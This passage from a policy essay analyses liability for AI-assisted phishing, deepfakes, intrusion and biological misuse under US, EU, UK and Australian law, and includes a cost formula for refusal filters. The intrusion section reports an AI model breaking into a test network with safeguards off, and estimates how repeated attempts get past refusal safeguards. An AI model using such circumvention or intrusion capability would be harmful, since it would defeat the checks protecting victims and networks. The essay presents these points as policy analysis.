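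### American hosts and registrars

American law largely protects hosts and registrars from victims' lawsuits. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. This protection usually continues even after someone tells the company about the harmful material, as a federal appeals court held in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997).

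In *Rigsby v. GoDaddy Inc* (2023), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applied Section 230 to the registrar GoDaddy. Scott Rigsby's charity had failed to pay the renewal fee for its domain, and a stranger registered the name and used it for a gambling information site. Rigsby sued GoDaddy. Section 230 blocked state-law claims, including one under Arizona's consumer fraud law, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's summary, *Scott Rigsby, et al v. GoDaddy Inc., et al*.

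In *Domain Name Sniping Covered by Section 230*, the law professor Eric Goldman quotes the court's reasoning that GoDaddy was offering "only a domain name and a platform". GoDaddy had not contributed to the gambling site's content. A Northline victim who sued the registrar or the host would probably get the same result, since neither company wrote the fake page.

The answer might differ for a registrar that suggests names like "facebook-login-page", as one in the *INFERMAL* study did. A victim could argue that the registrar had contributed to the deception, though the court in *Rigsby* did not have to decide that question.

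Section 230 does not limit trademark law, so the real courier may have a claim that its defrauded customers lack. Congress separately gave registrars some protection from trademark claims, which also defeated part of Rigsby's case. Even so, Meta got its fast track for takedowns at Newfold through a trademark lawsuit. Ordinary victims do not have that leverage, and they cannot enforce the registrar's contract with ICANN either.

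Another part of Section 230 protects companies that block too much. It covers services that in good faith restrict material they consider objectionable, and companies that supply filtering tools. In *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009), the same appeals court applied it to a security company whose software had blocked another company's program. In *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (2019), the court refused to extend the protection to a company accused of blocking a competitor's software to harm competition.

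If a browser's blocklist wrongly included the bakery's website, the bakery would therefore struggle to recover its lost sales. This protection makes it safer for mail providers and browser makers to act quickly on incomplete evidence, as they must to stop fast phishing campaigns, but it leaves the bakery to bear the losses from their mistakes. In effect, American law exempts these companies from paying for most of the fraud they miss and most of the honest material they block, so their main reason to be careful is to keep their customers.

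### When the company sells the advertisement

A platform that sells an advertisement can read it before showing it, and is paid to show it. The platform therefore has a better chance of stopping a scam than a domain registrar does, and less excuse for missing one. Section 230 still blocks many of the claims that victims bring against platforms.

The leading case is the Ninth Circuit's *Calise v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024). Goldman's *Court Fetishizes Facebook’s TOS Statement That It Takes “Appropriate” Content Moderation Actions* describes how Calise bought a car assembly kit through a Facebook advertisement. Facebook removed the advertisement after Calise complained, but the advertiser returned under a new name. According to Courthouse News, the appeals court held that Section 230 barred the claims for negligence, unjust enrichment and unfair competition. It revived the contract claims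 because Meta might have bound itself in its terms to take appropriate action against scam advertisements.

In September 2025 the trial judge let the contract claims continue but permanently dismissed a claim that Meta had negligently failed to warn people (Atkins, 2025, *Meta Can't Ditch Revived Contract Fight Over Scam Ads*). Goldman objects that the *Calise* approach lets plaintiffs get around Section 230 by describing a duty as something other than responsibility for someone else's content.

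A weakness that matters more for preventing fraud is that a platform can reduce its liability by promising less, if that liability depends on what it promised. A platform that removes scams diligently and says so in its terms could then face more lawsuits than one that promises nothing.

Much may depend on how a victim frames the complaint, as two cases about advertisements for Chinese penny stocks show. The advertisements were part of a scheme to push up the share price so that the promoters could sell at a profit. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, reports that in March 2026 the plaintiffs in *Suddeth v. Meta* lost on Section 230 after focusing on how Facebook's algorithms had spread the advertisements. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's generative AI had helped write the advertisements, and the court rejected Meta's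 Section 230 defence.

The *Bouck* court asked whether Meta had contributed materially to what made the advertisements unlawful. Tushnet (2026) explains in *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* that if Meta was sufficiently involved in creating or developing the advertisements, they came from Meta as well as the scammers. The judge let claims for aiding and abetting fraud, negligence and unjust enrichment go ahead.

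By June the judge had dismissed the case anyway, because federal securities law overrode the state-law claims. Securities law would not override claims over a parcel scam. But Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) points out that the March ruling assumed the plaintiffs' allegations were true, without deciding the facts, and does not bind other courts.

### Text that a model writes

*Bouck* is directly relevant to the companies that run AI models, because Section 230 protects a service only for information that someone else provided. When a user asks ChatGPT for a parcel notice, OpenAI's model writes nearly all the words.

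Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, said in 2023 that it would not protect ChatGPT's output, according to Reason's *Does Section 230 Protect AI*. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* considers the defence that a chatbot only "remixes" its training data, and argues that it should fail because the product's value lies in producing new text. The law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) reports that courts seem increasingly reluctant to dismiss generative AI cases early on Section 230 grounds.

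The question remains open, and the answer may depend on how AI is used. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* contrasts *Bouck* with *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), in which the same federal trial court held that a platform keeps its protection when it uses generative AI to moderate content. If other courts follow both rulings, a mail provider could use a language model to filter phishing without added legal risk, while a company whose model wrote the phishing email might have to defend itself at trial.

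Losing Section 230 would only remove a defence. Northline's victims would still have to find out which model wrote the notice, which the email does not reveal. Then they would have to show that the operator was at fault and that the theft depended on the operator's help. The operator's lawyers could cite the German university trial, which found no advantage in having AI write a generic email.

A claim about the fake page might be stronger, because a working password form under PayPal's name is more obviously deceptive than a polite notice. GPT 5 rarely produced such pages in Ji and colleagues' test, while GPT 4.1 usually did, so a plaintiff could argue that a safer design was possible. The operator could reply that the thief would otherwise have used a phishing kit.

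Broad liability for model operators would probably make them refuse more requests. If an operator earns almost nothing from writing a parcel notice but could lose a lawsuit over it, it might turn away every small business that asks for one. Developers of open-weight models, who can't control them after release, might not publish them.

Under *Bouck*'s reasoning, a company that combines an AI website builder with hosting might lose Section 230's protection for a fake page that its AI designed but keep it for a phishing kit that a customer uploaded to the same server. This could happen even if the victim's loss and the company's ability to remove the page were the same in both cases. A company worried about lawsuits would then have reason to check the AI-made pages first, or to stop offering the builder.

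### Acting on notices in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, protects a host from liability for illegal material only while the host does not know about it. Once it knows, it must remove the material promptly to keep that protection. Article 16 requires every host to provide an easy way to report illegal material electronically. A report counts as knowledge if it is precise enough for a careful host to recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination.

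A report that shows the real Northline's address next to a copy on an unrelated domain should meet that standard. If the host ignores it, a victim can try to sue under national law, and a regulator can investigate whether the host handles reports properly. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. An American host that ignored the same report would usually keep its immunity from the victim's claim.

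The duty is weaker for companies further from the page. The Act's introductory text lists domain registries and registrars, along with email and messaging, as examples of "mere conduit" services. Such services can keep their protection even when they know about illegal material, though a court or authority can still order them to act. Proxy services like Cloudflare's may count as "caching" services, which generally must remove a stored copy once the original is gone or an authority has ordered its removal. So the company an investigator finds first may have less legal reason to act than the host behind it.

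That division suits hacked sites like the bakery's, where the host can act more precisely than the registrar. It suits northline-redelivery.example less well, because only the attacker uses that domain.

Even a well-designed duty to act on notices has limited effect, because most victims may visit the page before anyone reports it. To protect them, the host would have to find the page without waiting for a notice. The Act allows this, and under Article 7 a host does not lose its protection merely because it looks for illegal material in good faith.

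But Article 8 bars governments from requiring these services to monitor everything their customers store or send. A law that made hosts check every page for phishing before publication would probably conflict with it. The ban prevents governments from turning hosts into censors of all their customers, but it also lets hosts decide whether to run the most valuable checks against fast phishing.

The Act also gives a host some reason to be careful about what it removes. The host must tell the customer why it took material down, and larger online platforms must offer an internal appeal and can suspend people who repeatedly send unfounded reports. Removal is still safer for a host in doubt, because the host may be liable for a fake bank that stays online, and an honest shop taken offline for a day can rarely afford to sue.

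### Defective products and stolen money

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not careless, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. The directive therefore seems to offer a way to make an AI company pay for harm from a phishing page its system helped create.

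The directive won't give most victims a claim, because it doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as when a thief buys a television with a stolen card number. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that isn't used professionally. A victim might have a claim if the attack also destroyed family photographs, but would still have to show that the AI model was defective and that the defect caused the loss.

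The directive also doesn't cover free and open-source software that people supply outside a business. That exemption would protect a volunteer who publishes an uncensored model, but not a company that sells a product built on it. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made some negligence claims about AI easier to prove, so those claims depend mostly on ordinary national rules, which differ between countries.

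### Making payment firms repay the victim

Banks never see the parcel notice, but they can act after the victim has made a mistake, and the law has long given them a reason to. In the United States, a cardholder generally owes no more than $50 when a thief uses a stolen credit card number. The card company or the merchant bears the rest, which helps explain why a bank might block a strange charge, as one did for the retired doctor in the Reuters trial.

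Those rules help much less when victims send the money themselves. A thief who has collected card details through the Northline page might later phone the victim, claim to be from their bank and persuade them to move savings to a "safe" account. British regulators call this an authorised push payment (APP) scam, a term that also covers romance scams and fake investments if the victim pays by bank transfer.

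Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund most individuals and small businesses who lose money this way through the country's main systems for bank transfers. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. Refunds are capped at £85,000 per claim, and a firm can refuse a claim if the customer was grossly careless.

The split gives both firms a reason to look for fraud. The sending bank can see that a customer is suddenly emptying a savings account, and the receiving bank can see that a new account is collecting transfers from strangers. Either can stop the payment or freeze the money. The social network or phone company that carried the scam pays nothing under this rule, even if it could easily have stopped the first message.

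The refund requirement is the only new liability rule with measured results. Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection* estimates that it reduced losses through Faster Payments, the system used for most of these transfers, by about 21%, or £73 million a year. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* adds that there were nearly 35,000 fewer scams. The regulator commissioned the evaluation and has an interest in a good result, but the estimate is still better evidence than a vendor's claim about its own customers.

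The refunded share of all APP claims also rose, from 54% to 65%, and firms now refund 97% of claims that fall within the rule. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that victims got back £316 million in the first 18 months, or about £210 million a year. Most of that money shifted losses from customers to payment firms without preventing the theft, so the £73 million is the better measure of prevention.

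Some of the £73 million may still have gone to thieves. The 21% fall covers only one payment system, so it leaves out losses to scammers who switched to asking for cryptocurrency or card payments. The regulator also points to especially large improvements at the firms that previously had the most fraud. Good incentives should have that effect, but firms tend to improve after an unusually bad year anyway.

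Frontier Economics' *Independent APP scams evaluation final report presentation* finds that the quantified benefits appear to exceed the quantified costs. It covers only the first year and states that it cannot draw conclusions about long-running scams, which victims may not report for months. Romance scams often last for months.

A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy finds reduction* (2026) reports that the regulator found no evidence that refunds had made customers significantly less careful. Firms rejected only 3% of claims on the grounds that the customer had taken too little care. The regulator also did not find that payment firms had left the market.

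A cautious bank can still delay a legitimate payment, such as a house deposit on the day of the purchase. But the bank can release the payment after calling the customer, so the mistake usually does less damage than wrongly suspending a business's domain.

Many victims fall outside the rule. Of about 438,300 claims in the first 18 months, 301,500 qualified. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) reports that the regulator planned to consult formally on changes in December 2026.

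### Charging platforms as well as banks

The European Union's payment reform places responsibility first on payment firms, but also on some platforms. Under the agreed text, a payment firm that lacks adequate fraud prevention must cover its customers' losses, according to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*. Payment firms must also check that the payee's name matches the account number. If a thief impersonates the customer's own payment firm, the customer gets a full refund after reporting the fraud to the firm and the police, according to PYMNTS. The telephone call about a safe account would qualify for this refund, but the original Northline notice would not, because it impersonates a courier.

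An online platform that learns of fraudulent content and fails to remove it will have to repay payment firms that have refunded the victims, as McCann FitzGerald's *Payment Services Directive 3* explains. This is sensible because the bank and the platform each hold part of the evidence. The bank learns from its customers which advertisements led to thefts, and the platform can take those advertisements down. The bank also has the money and records to pursue a claim that a single victim would abandon.

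Like other duties that begin with a notice, the rule comes too late for the first victims. It may also encourage banks to report advertisements on weak evidence, because each report improves their chance of recovering money later. A platform loses one sale if it removes an honest company's advertisement, but could be liable for many refunds if it keeps a fraudulent one.

The reform also requires the largest platforms and search engines to check, before anyone sees an advertisement for financial services, that the company behind it has the right authorisation. They can do this using a public register, so they should reject few honest advertisers. The rule should obstruct fake investment schemes, but it would not affect an advertisement from a fake courier.

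Ecovis' *RegRally Insights* (2026) reports that the Parliament's economic committee voted on the agreed text on 5 May 2026. The new duties will apply only after formal adoption and a transition period, so there are no results to measure yet.

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework requires banks, telecoms companies and certain digital platforms to take reasonable steps against scams, rather than promising most victims a refund. The government named the three industries in May 2026, and HSF Kramer's *Stage 1 of the Scams Prevention Framework* (2026) describes draft codes that set out what companies in each would have to do. Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Developing the Scams Prevention Framework* says the framework will take full effect on 31 March 2027.

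Australia's law comes closest to the theory's answer for losses that several companies have to prevent together. A phone company can block the scam text, a platform can remove the advertisement and a bank can hold the payment, and each is responsible for its own part. Victims can complain about all three to the Australian Financial Complaints Authority, according to *Scams Prevention Framework*, published by the financial regulator ASIC. Netcraft, which sells scam protection, notes that the law also allows private lawsuits and sets two levels of penalty.

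If "reasonable" is defined vaguely, companies could block anything suspicious or spend more on records than on prevention. The law addresses the first danger by protecting a company that blocks something in good faith for up to 28 days while it investigates, provided the block is proportionate and the company lifts it promptly if the suspicion proves wrong. Even so, 28 days without a Facebook page would be expensive for the bakery.

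The first industries the framework covers do not include registrars, ordinary web hosts or AI developers, so it tests whether companies close to the victim can reduce fraud without new duties for those that supply the attacker's tools. Financier Worldwide's *Australia’s world-leading scams prevention framework is nearing implementation* reports that the financial regulator has already obtained an A$35 million penalty from a bank for failings in scam prevention. The penalty shows that existing law can punish a careless bank, but gives little evidence of whether the wider duties will reduce scams.

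### What the bills in Congress would do

Most pending American bills on AI deal with disasters or with models that act against their developers' wishes. In phishing, by contrast, the model usually follows a person's harmful instructions.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Suppose a legitimate courier asks an AI agent to collect overdue fees, and the agent, without being told to, poses as a bank and steals customers' passwords. The customers might have a claim against the developer. If a thief tells the same agent to steal the passwords, the user intended the action, so this liability would not obviously apply.

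The draft's other measures could still reduce misuse. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) also proposes safety frameworks, civil penalties and incident reports. A regulator could use such powers to demand better account monitoring. But penalties for breaking federal rules would not repay Northline's victims, and the ability to write a parcel notice is unlikely to make a model seem unacceptably dangerous.

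Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. At that stage, a regulator can test how often a model copies a bank's login page, but it cannot know which users will later put a copy online for phishing.

The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) concerns "catastrophic risk", which by definition excludes ordinary phishing. A single incident must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It must also involve help with certain weapons, a model that escapes control, or serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight.

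Phishing losses, spread over many separate thefts, would rarely meet that test. The bill also excludes information available elsewhere in much the same form, so it would exclude most of what a phishing kit contains. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Hashim and colleagues describe the new version as the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

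Other proposals could reach misuse by users, depending on how courts read them. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted to give AI companies a duty of care, which could extend to foreseeable fraud. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* has separate rules for a model's developer and the company that deploys it. To show that a design is defective under the act, a claimant must prove that the developer could have reduced a foreseeable risk by using a reasonable alternative design.

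A phishing victim might argue that a filter on copied login pages was such an alternative. The developer would answer that the filter also blocks web designers, and the court would have to decide whether the protection was worth the lost uses. That is a better question than whether the model ever helped a criminal, but answering it would require expensive expert evidence in a case over a few hundred dollars.

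Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would instead shield AI developers from liability if they publish information about their models, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025). Publishing how a company tests its safeguards could help outsiders judge them, but the shield would weaken the company's financial reason to improve its safeguards.

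States could go further than Congress, because none of the three main bills would override stronger state laws. The *Product Liability Model Bill* (2026), a template for states from the campaign group Future of Life Institute, would treat the most advanced models as products and their developers as manufacturers. It would allow joint and several liability, under which a victim can recover the whole loss from any one of the companies responsible. The victim would not have to sue each of them, but the richest company may have to pay for a failure that another could have prevented more cheaply.

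The text makes an exception when a third party has substantially altered the model. This is fair to a developer whose safeguards someone else removed, but the victim would then have to pursue that person, who may be as hard to find as the thief.

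## Whether the answer holds for sexual imagery, intrusion and biological weapons

A fake login page harms nobody until the attacker puts it online and brings people to it, so registrars, hosts, mail providers and browsers can all act after the model has produced it. They may not have that chance with other kinds of misuse. For each kind, we can ask what else must happen after the model produces its output before anyone is harmed, and who controls those steps.

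### Sexual images of children

Someone who uses a model to make a sexual image of a real child has wronged that child, even if nobody else ever sees the image. Sharing it or using it for blackmail would make things worse, but no host or mail provider can prevent the harm done by making it. Croft (2026), in *Man sentenced after using AI to make sexual images of minors*, reports on a man who stocked drink machines in Georgia schools and used AI to turn pictures of minors into abuse material. Officials counted more than 150 victims, and he received a 40-year prison sentence.

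Refusing these requests does almost no harm to honest customers, because none of them needs such an image. The hard cases involve age. Rescorla points out that it is hard to tell people just under 18 from people just over it, so an operator that allows explicit images of adults will make some mistakes.

Distribution controls are also weaker against new images. Tools such as PhotoDNA compare each picture with a database of digital fingerprints from known abuse images, and the database has no fingerprint for a newly generated picture.

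All of this favours control at the model, but some people run the model themselves. In Lee (2026), *United States v. Anderegg*, a federal appeals court considered the case against a software engineer who allegedly made hundreds of abuse images with Stable Diffusion, an image generator. He had installed it on his laptop, so no operator could have refused his requests. The case began when Meta noticed that an Instagram user had sent such images to a minor, and reported it. A distribution platform therefore detected images that no AI company could see, but only after the minor had received them.

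The children in those images were invented, and the court held in August 2026 that the American Constitution protects possessing such images at home. It followed older Supreme Court decisions but was concerned about how well those decisions fit images that look almost exactly like photographs of real abuse. The charges of producing the images, distributing them and sending them to a minor still stand, and the government may ban possession at home when the child is real. *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography* (Lyons, 2026) argues that the scale of AI-generated material is a reason to reconsider the Supreme Court's reasoning.

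The ruling limits what the government can punish, but does not require any company to make the images. It also shows that the argument about immediate harm is strongest for images of real children. If the child is invented, the harm depends more on what people later do with the image, such as showing it to a minor.

### Why a model can't check consent

Whether an intimate image of an adult is abusive usually depends on consent. A woman who wants an erotic picture of herself and a former boyfriend who wants one of her can upload the same photograph and type the same request. As with the parcel notice, the model can't distinguish the legitimate request from the abusive one.

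However, a blanket refusal would block far fewer legitimate uses here than it would for email. Refusing to undress real people in photographs would disappoint some adults who want such pictures of themselves, and perhaps some artists, whereas refusing to write emails would make a model useless to almost every business. Software that detects nudity already exists, and Rescorla notes that many mainstream companies ban more than the law requires. Apple's and Google's app stores, for example, restrict pornographic apps. Operators can also refuse to depict people they recognise, but this protects celebrities and not a user's classmates.

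Writing this refusal into law is harder. Minnesota banned "nudification" from 1 August 2026. According to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026), the law prohibits website operators and software developers from letting users create realistic images that show an intimate body part of an identifiable person that was not visible in the original photograph. Elon Musk's xAI sued on free-speech grounds, and in October an appeals court put the law on hold while the case continues. Masnick (2026), who thinks people should shun these apps, still considers the law far too broad and clearly unconstitutional.

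Even if every large company refused these requests, many people would have other tools. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted almost 35,000 downloadable models for making deepfakes, mostly on the model-sharing site Civitai. People had downloaded them nearly 15 million times. Of more than 2,000 that the researchers examined closely, 96% targeted women, including Instagram users with few followers. Sharing sites are a useful place to act because anyone who downloads one of these models can make unlimited images with it. The sites' terms already prohibited much of this material, but the researchers found enforcement lacking.

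One model's refusal may matter little when a user has many others to try. James Strahler, an Ohio man, had more than 24 AI platforms and over 100 web-based models on his phone, according to *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*, from NCOSE, an American campaign group against sexual exploitation.

### Removing an image within 48 hours

An intimate image of an adult usually does further harm when other people see it, so platforms can prevent some of the harm by removing it. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became American law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish such images without consent, including AI-made ones. Since 19 May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. According to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's guide, platforms must also remove duplicates, and the duty covers services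 that provide a forum for users' content. A platform that fails to comply faces a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation.

A 48-hour removal deadline would be nearly useless against phishing, since the average attack in *Sunrise to Sunset* lasted 21 hours from the first victim to the last. An intimate image can humiliate someone for years, so removing it on the second day may still prevent most of the viewing if no one has copied it to another site.

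The victim also has to know about the image. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) tells people to complain to the agency if a platform has not acted within 48 hours of a removal request, which they can make only after finding the image. The FTC (2026) says it also monitors compliance.

Takedowns do little about images that someone sends directly. Cole (2026), in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, describes how a man named Strahler harassed a woman and her mother with calls and texts, including AI-made sexual images of the woman. He also posted images on websites. He pleaded guilty to cyberstalking, publishing digital forgeries and other offences, and was sentenced to 15 years in prison in September 2026.

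Cole also reports that free-speech advocates worry people could use the 48-hour rule to censor lawful material. Platforms have little time to investigate a request, and deleting a lawful picture is usually safer for them than risking the penalty.

Around the time enforcement began, the FTC reminded 15 large companies of their duties and warned 12 that offer "nudify" tools. It told these 12 that they appeared to lack a way for victims to request removal. Requiring a removal process is an awkward way to regulate an image generator, because it does nothing about a picture that a user has already saved. Minnesota's law at least addresses the making of the image.

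The U.S. government has also acted through domain names, seizing CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com in June 2026. The domains had published hundreds of thousands of sexual deepfakes of famous women, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. Italian police had reported the website, and French authorities made an arrest in Nice. Seizing a domain devoted to such images carries much less risk for bystanders than suspending Telegram's did. A judge also had to find probable cause first, and judges can ask for evidence about consent, which a model can't.

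### Whether closing one site moved the images elsewhere

MrDeepfakes, one of the best-known sites for sexual deepfakes, closed on 5 May 2025 after a company it depended on permanently withdrew its service. A week earlier, the House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied what happened on three other sites from November 2024 to September 2025.

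To estimate how many deepfake posts each site would have had without these events, they took a weighted average of the weekly posts in other pornographic categories, choosing weights that made it closely track the deepfake category before the House vote. The estimated effect in a given week is D − (w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + …), where D is the number of deepfake posts, C₁, C₂ and so on are the numbers of posts in the other categories, and the weights w₁, w₂ and so on add up to 1.

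Deepfake posts exceeded this estimate by an average of 737 a week on a forum the researchers call Website A. On 4chan's board for sexual requests, posts exceeded the estimate by 3,294 a week. Of 1,000 opening posts the researchers sampled and read from that board, 86% asked for synthetic sexual images, mostly of private individuals such as girlfriends, coworkers and classmates. On Website B, posts labelled as AI-generated rose by 103 a week, while two related categories showed no clear change.

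Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the activity mostly moved. Their data show convincingly that activity on these sites did not fall, but the evidence that it moved is weaker because they did not follow individual users. The rise on Website A began in March, before either event. 4chan was offline for much of April, so its before-and-after comparison is less reliable.

People leaving MrDeepfakes can't easily explain the size of the increase either. That site averaged roughly 130 posts a week (48,734 in about seven years), far fewer than the increase on Website A alone. Its activity may have been higher near the end, but better and cheaper AI tools could also have raised deepfake posts everywhere, and the comparison with other kinds of pornography would not remove that effect.

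The study gives reason to doubt that closing one site is enough. It doesn't test whether the removal duty works, because it ended eight months before platforms had to obey the 48-hour rule and the researchers saw no evidence that these sites were removing images.

### Breaking into networks

Phishing is a common way into a company's network, but an attacker can also exploit a flaw in software that the company has connected to the internet. This may not require an email, a new domain or a mistake by an employee, so registrars and mail providers may have nothing to stop. The attack succeeds only if the flaw remains open and the intruder escapes notice. The software's maker can patch the flaw, and the company decides when to install the patch and how closely to watch for intruders.

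AI models have become very good at breaking into computer networks. In December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, which used a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to succeed on the institute's earlier, easier network, had done so in three of ten attempts.

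The institute had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result therefore shows what the model can do without safeguards or a security team, but not how much either would help. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless says organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

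Refusals might hinder an intruder more than a phisher. OpenAI says Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would give an attacker about a 59% chance of getting at least one answer. One answer is enough for a phisher who wants a fake parcel notice, but an intrusion takes many steps. Hours of work against one network also give the model's operator far more to notice. OpenAI sets stricter limits on accounts it considers risky and monitors more of their activity.

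But security staff ask for much of the same help as attackers, and the older models in Campbell and colleagues' study often refused them. Rescorla doubts that safeguards can reliably distinguish research from attacks, and notes that researchers have already demonstrated similar abilities in open-weight models.

A patch permanently closes a flaw wherever people install it, whichever model an attacker uses, while a takedown removes only one fake page. Mozilla reported that Anthropic's Mythos model found 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. Mozilla had early access to the model, but Rescorla expects that for many other defenders, attackers with similar tools will find the same flaws before patches reach everyone. He wants governments to help hospitals, utilities and underfunded open-source projects first.

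Mozilla's experience suggests that early access is a more useful model-layer control than refusing everyone. If a developer gives a new model to the makers of important software before releasing it widely, those makers can repair flaws before most attackers can use the model to look for them.

### Biological weapons

Biological attacks are far rarer than phishing, but one could kill a great many people, and nobody could undo the harm. Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer controls at later stages, but think that severe enough harm can justify even fairly blunt limits on a model. Suppose, for illustration, that a limit lowers by one in 100,000 the yearly chance of an attack that would kill a million people. It would save ten lives a year on average, which might justify a good deal of inconvenience for honest biologists.

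Nobody knows the real probabilities, which weakens this argument. With a large enough imagined disaster, the same arithmetic could justify almost any restriction. But it would also be unwise to wait for better data. Blocklist operators can measure thousands of failures and improve, and a bank can refund a customer, but learning to prevent pandemics this way would mean suffering several of them.

Publishing a model is also irreversible, so Anderljung and Hazell think developers should sometimes keep high-risk models closed.

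Rescorla argues, by contrast, that open-weight models are already available and that defences will largely have to be physical. Suppliers can restrict dangerous ingredients and watch for attempts to buy them. Companies that make DNA to order can check for requests that might help someone build a dangerous agent.

A model helps an attacker more when knowledge is the main obstacle. It probably isn't for nuclear weapons. Rescorla cites an experiment in which two physicists designed a plausible bomb using only published literature, but getting the nuclear material would have been much harder. For biological weapons, many of the materials are readily available but the laboratory work is difficult, and some evidence suggests that models can outperform experts at answering questions about laboratory technique. Rescorla's own evidence therefore suggests that limits on models are more useful against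 biological weapons than against nuclear ones, and that restrictions on ingredients are less useful.

DNA orders are a promising checkpoint because the company can check both the requested sequence and the customer before it ships anything. A registrar can similarly check a suspicious domain name before selling it, but a laboratory can usually tolerate a delay better than someone setting up a website. But screening only covers orders placed with companies that do it, and Rescorla notes that AI might help someone design a biological agent that evades it.

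Using both controls makes sense. In an invented example, if refusals stopped half of would-be attackers and checks on DNA orders stopped nine in ten of the rest, 5% would get through, compared with 10% with the DNA checks alone. The real benefit would be smaller if the people skilled enough to get around one control could also get around the other. Refusals by one AI company would add little if others answered the same questions, as when the biology platform that Anthropic banned turned to more permissive models.

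### What a delay is worth

The case for having the model refuse is strongest when few honest people want the output and nobody can prevent the harm afterwards. Both conditions hold for abuse images of real children, but not for a parcel delivery notice, which many honest people want and which can still be blocked on its way to the victim if a scammer sends it. Computer intrusion and biology are harder cases because honest experts need much of the same help and the later defences exist but may fail.

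The value of refusals also depends on what attackers can do while they wait for a good enough open-weight model. Rescorla puts the historical gap between the best closed models and the best Chinese ones, which include the leading open-weight models, at about six months to a year. The gap does little to prevent fake intimate images, because the tools people have already downloaded can make them well enough. For intrusion, six months gives software makers time to fix flaws that attackers would find with the next open model. Dangerous biological knowledge can't be patched, so the same six months would help mainly if governments and suppliers used them to improve checks on materials and DNA orders.

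## What it costs to stop an attack at each layer

Phishing, unlike a biological attack, happens so often that we can try to estimate what each control costs for every person it protects. The formula is:

cost per victim protected = (R + W) / (V × c × t × s)

R is the cost of running the control, including computers and staff. W is the cost to honest people it wrongly blocks, such as the bakery's lost orders. V is the number of people who would become victims over the same period without this control but with all the others in place. Without that last condition, a mail provider and a browser maker could both claim to have saved the same person.

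Of the other three, coverage (c) is the share of attacks that the control catches. Timing (t) is the share of victims who would arrive after the control acts. The last (s) is the share of attackers who give up instead of moving to another tool or provider. Multiplying the three assumes they are unrelated. If a blocklist catches mostly small attacks, for example, it protects fewer people than the formula gives.

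The cost per victim is useful only when compared with what the victim would lose. Spending $100 per victim is worthwhile to save someone's pension but not to save a $3 redelivery fee.

To make the layers comparable, the examples below count costs for 100 attacks and assume that each would otherwise have ten victims.

### Refusing requests at the model

Suppose 1 in 10,000 requests to write an email is for phishing, and a filter catches 99% of those but also blocks 1% of honest requests. Out of a million requests, 100 are for phishing, and the filter catches 99 of them. It also blocks 9,999 honest requests, or about 101 for every phishing request it catches. This happens even with a very accurate filter because honest requests are so much more common.

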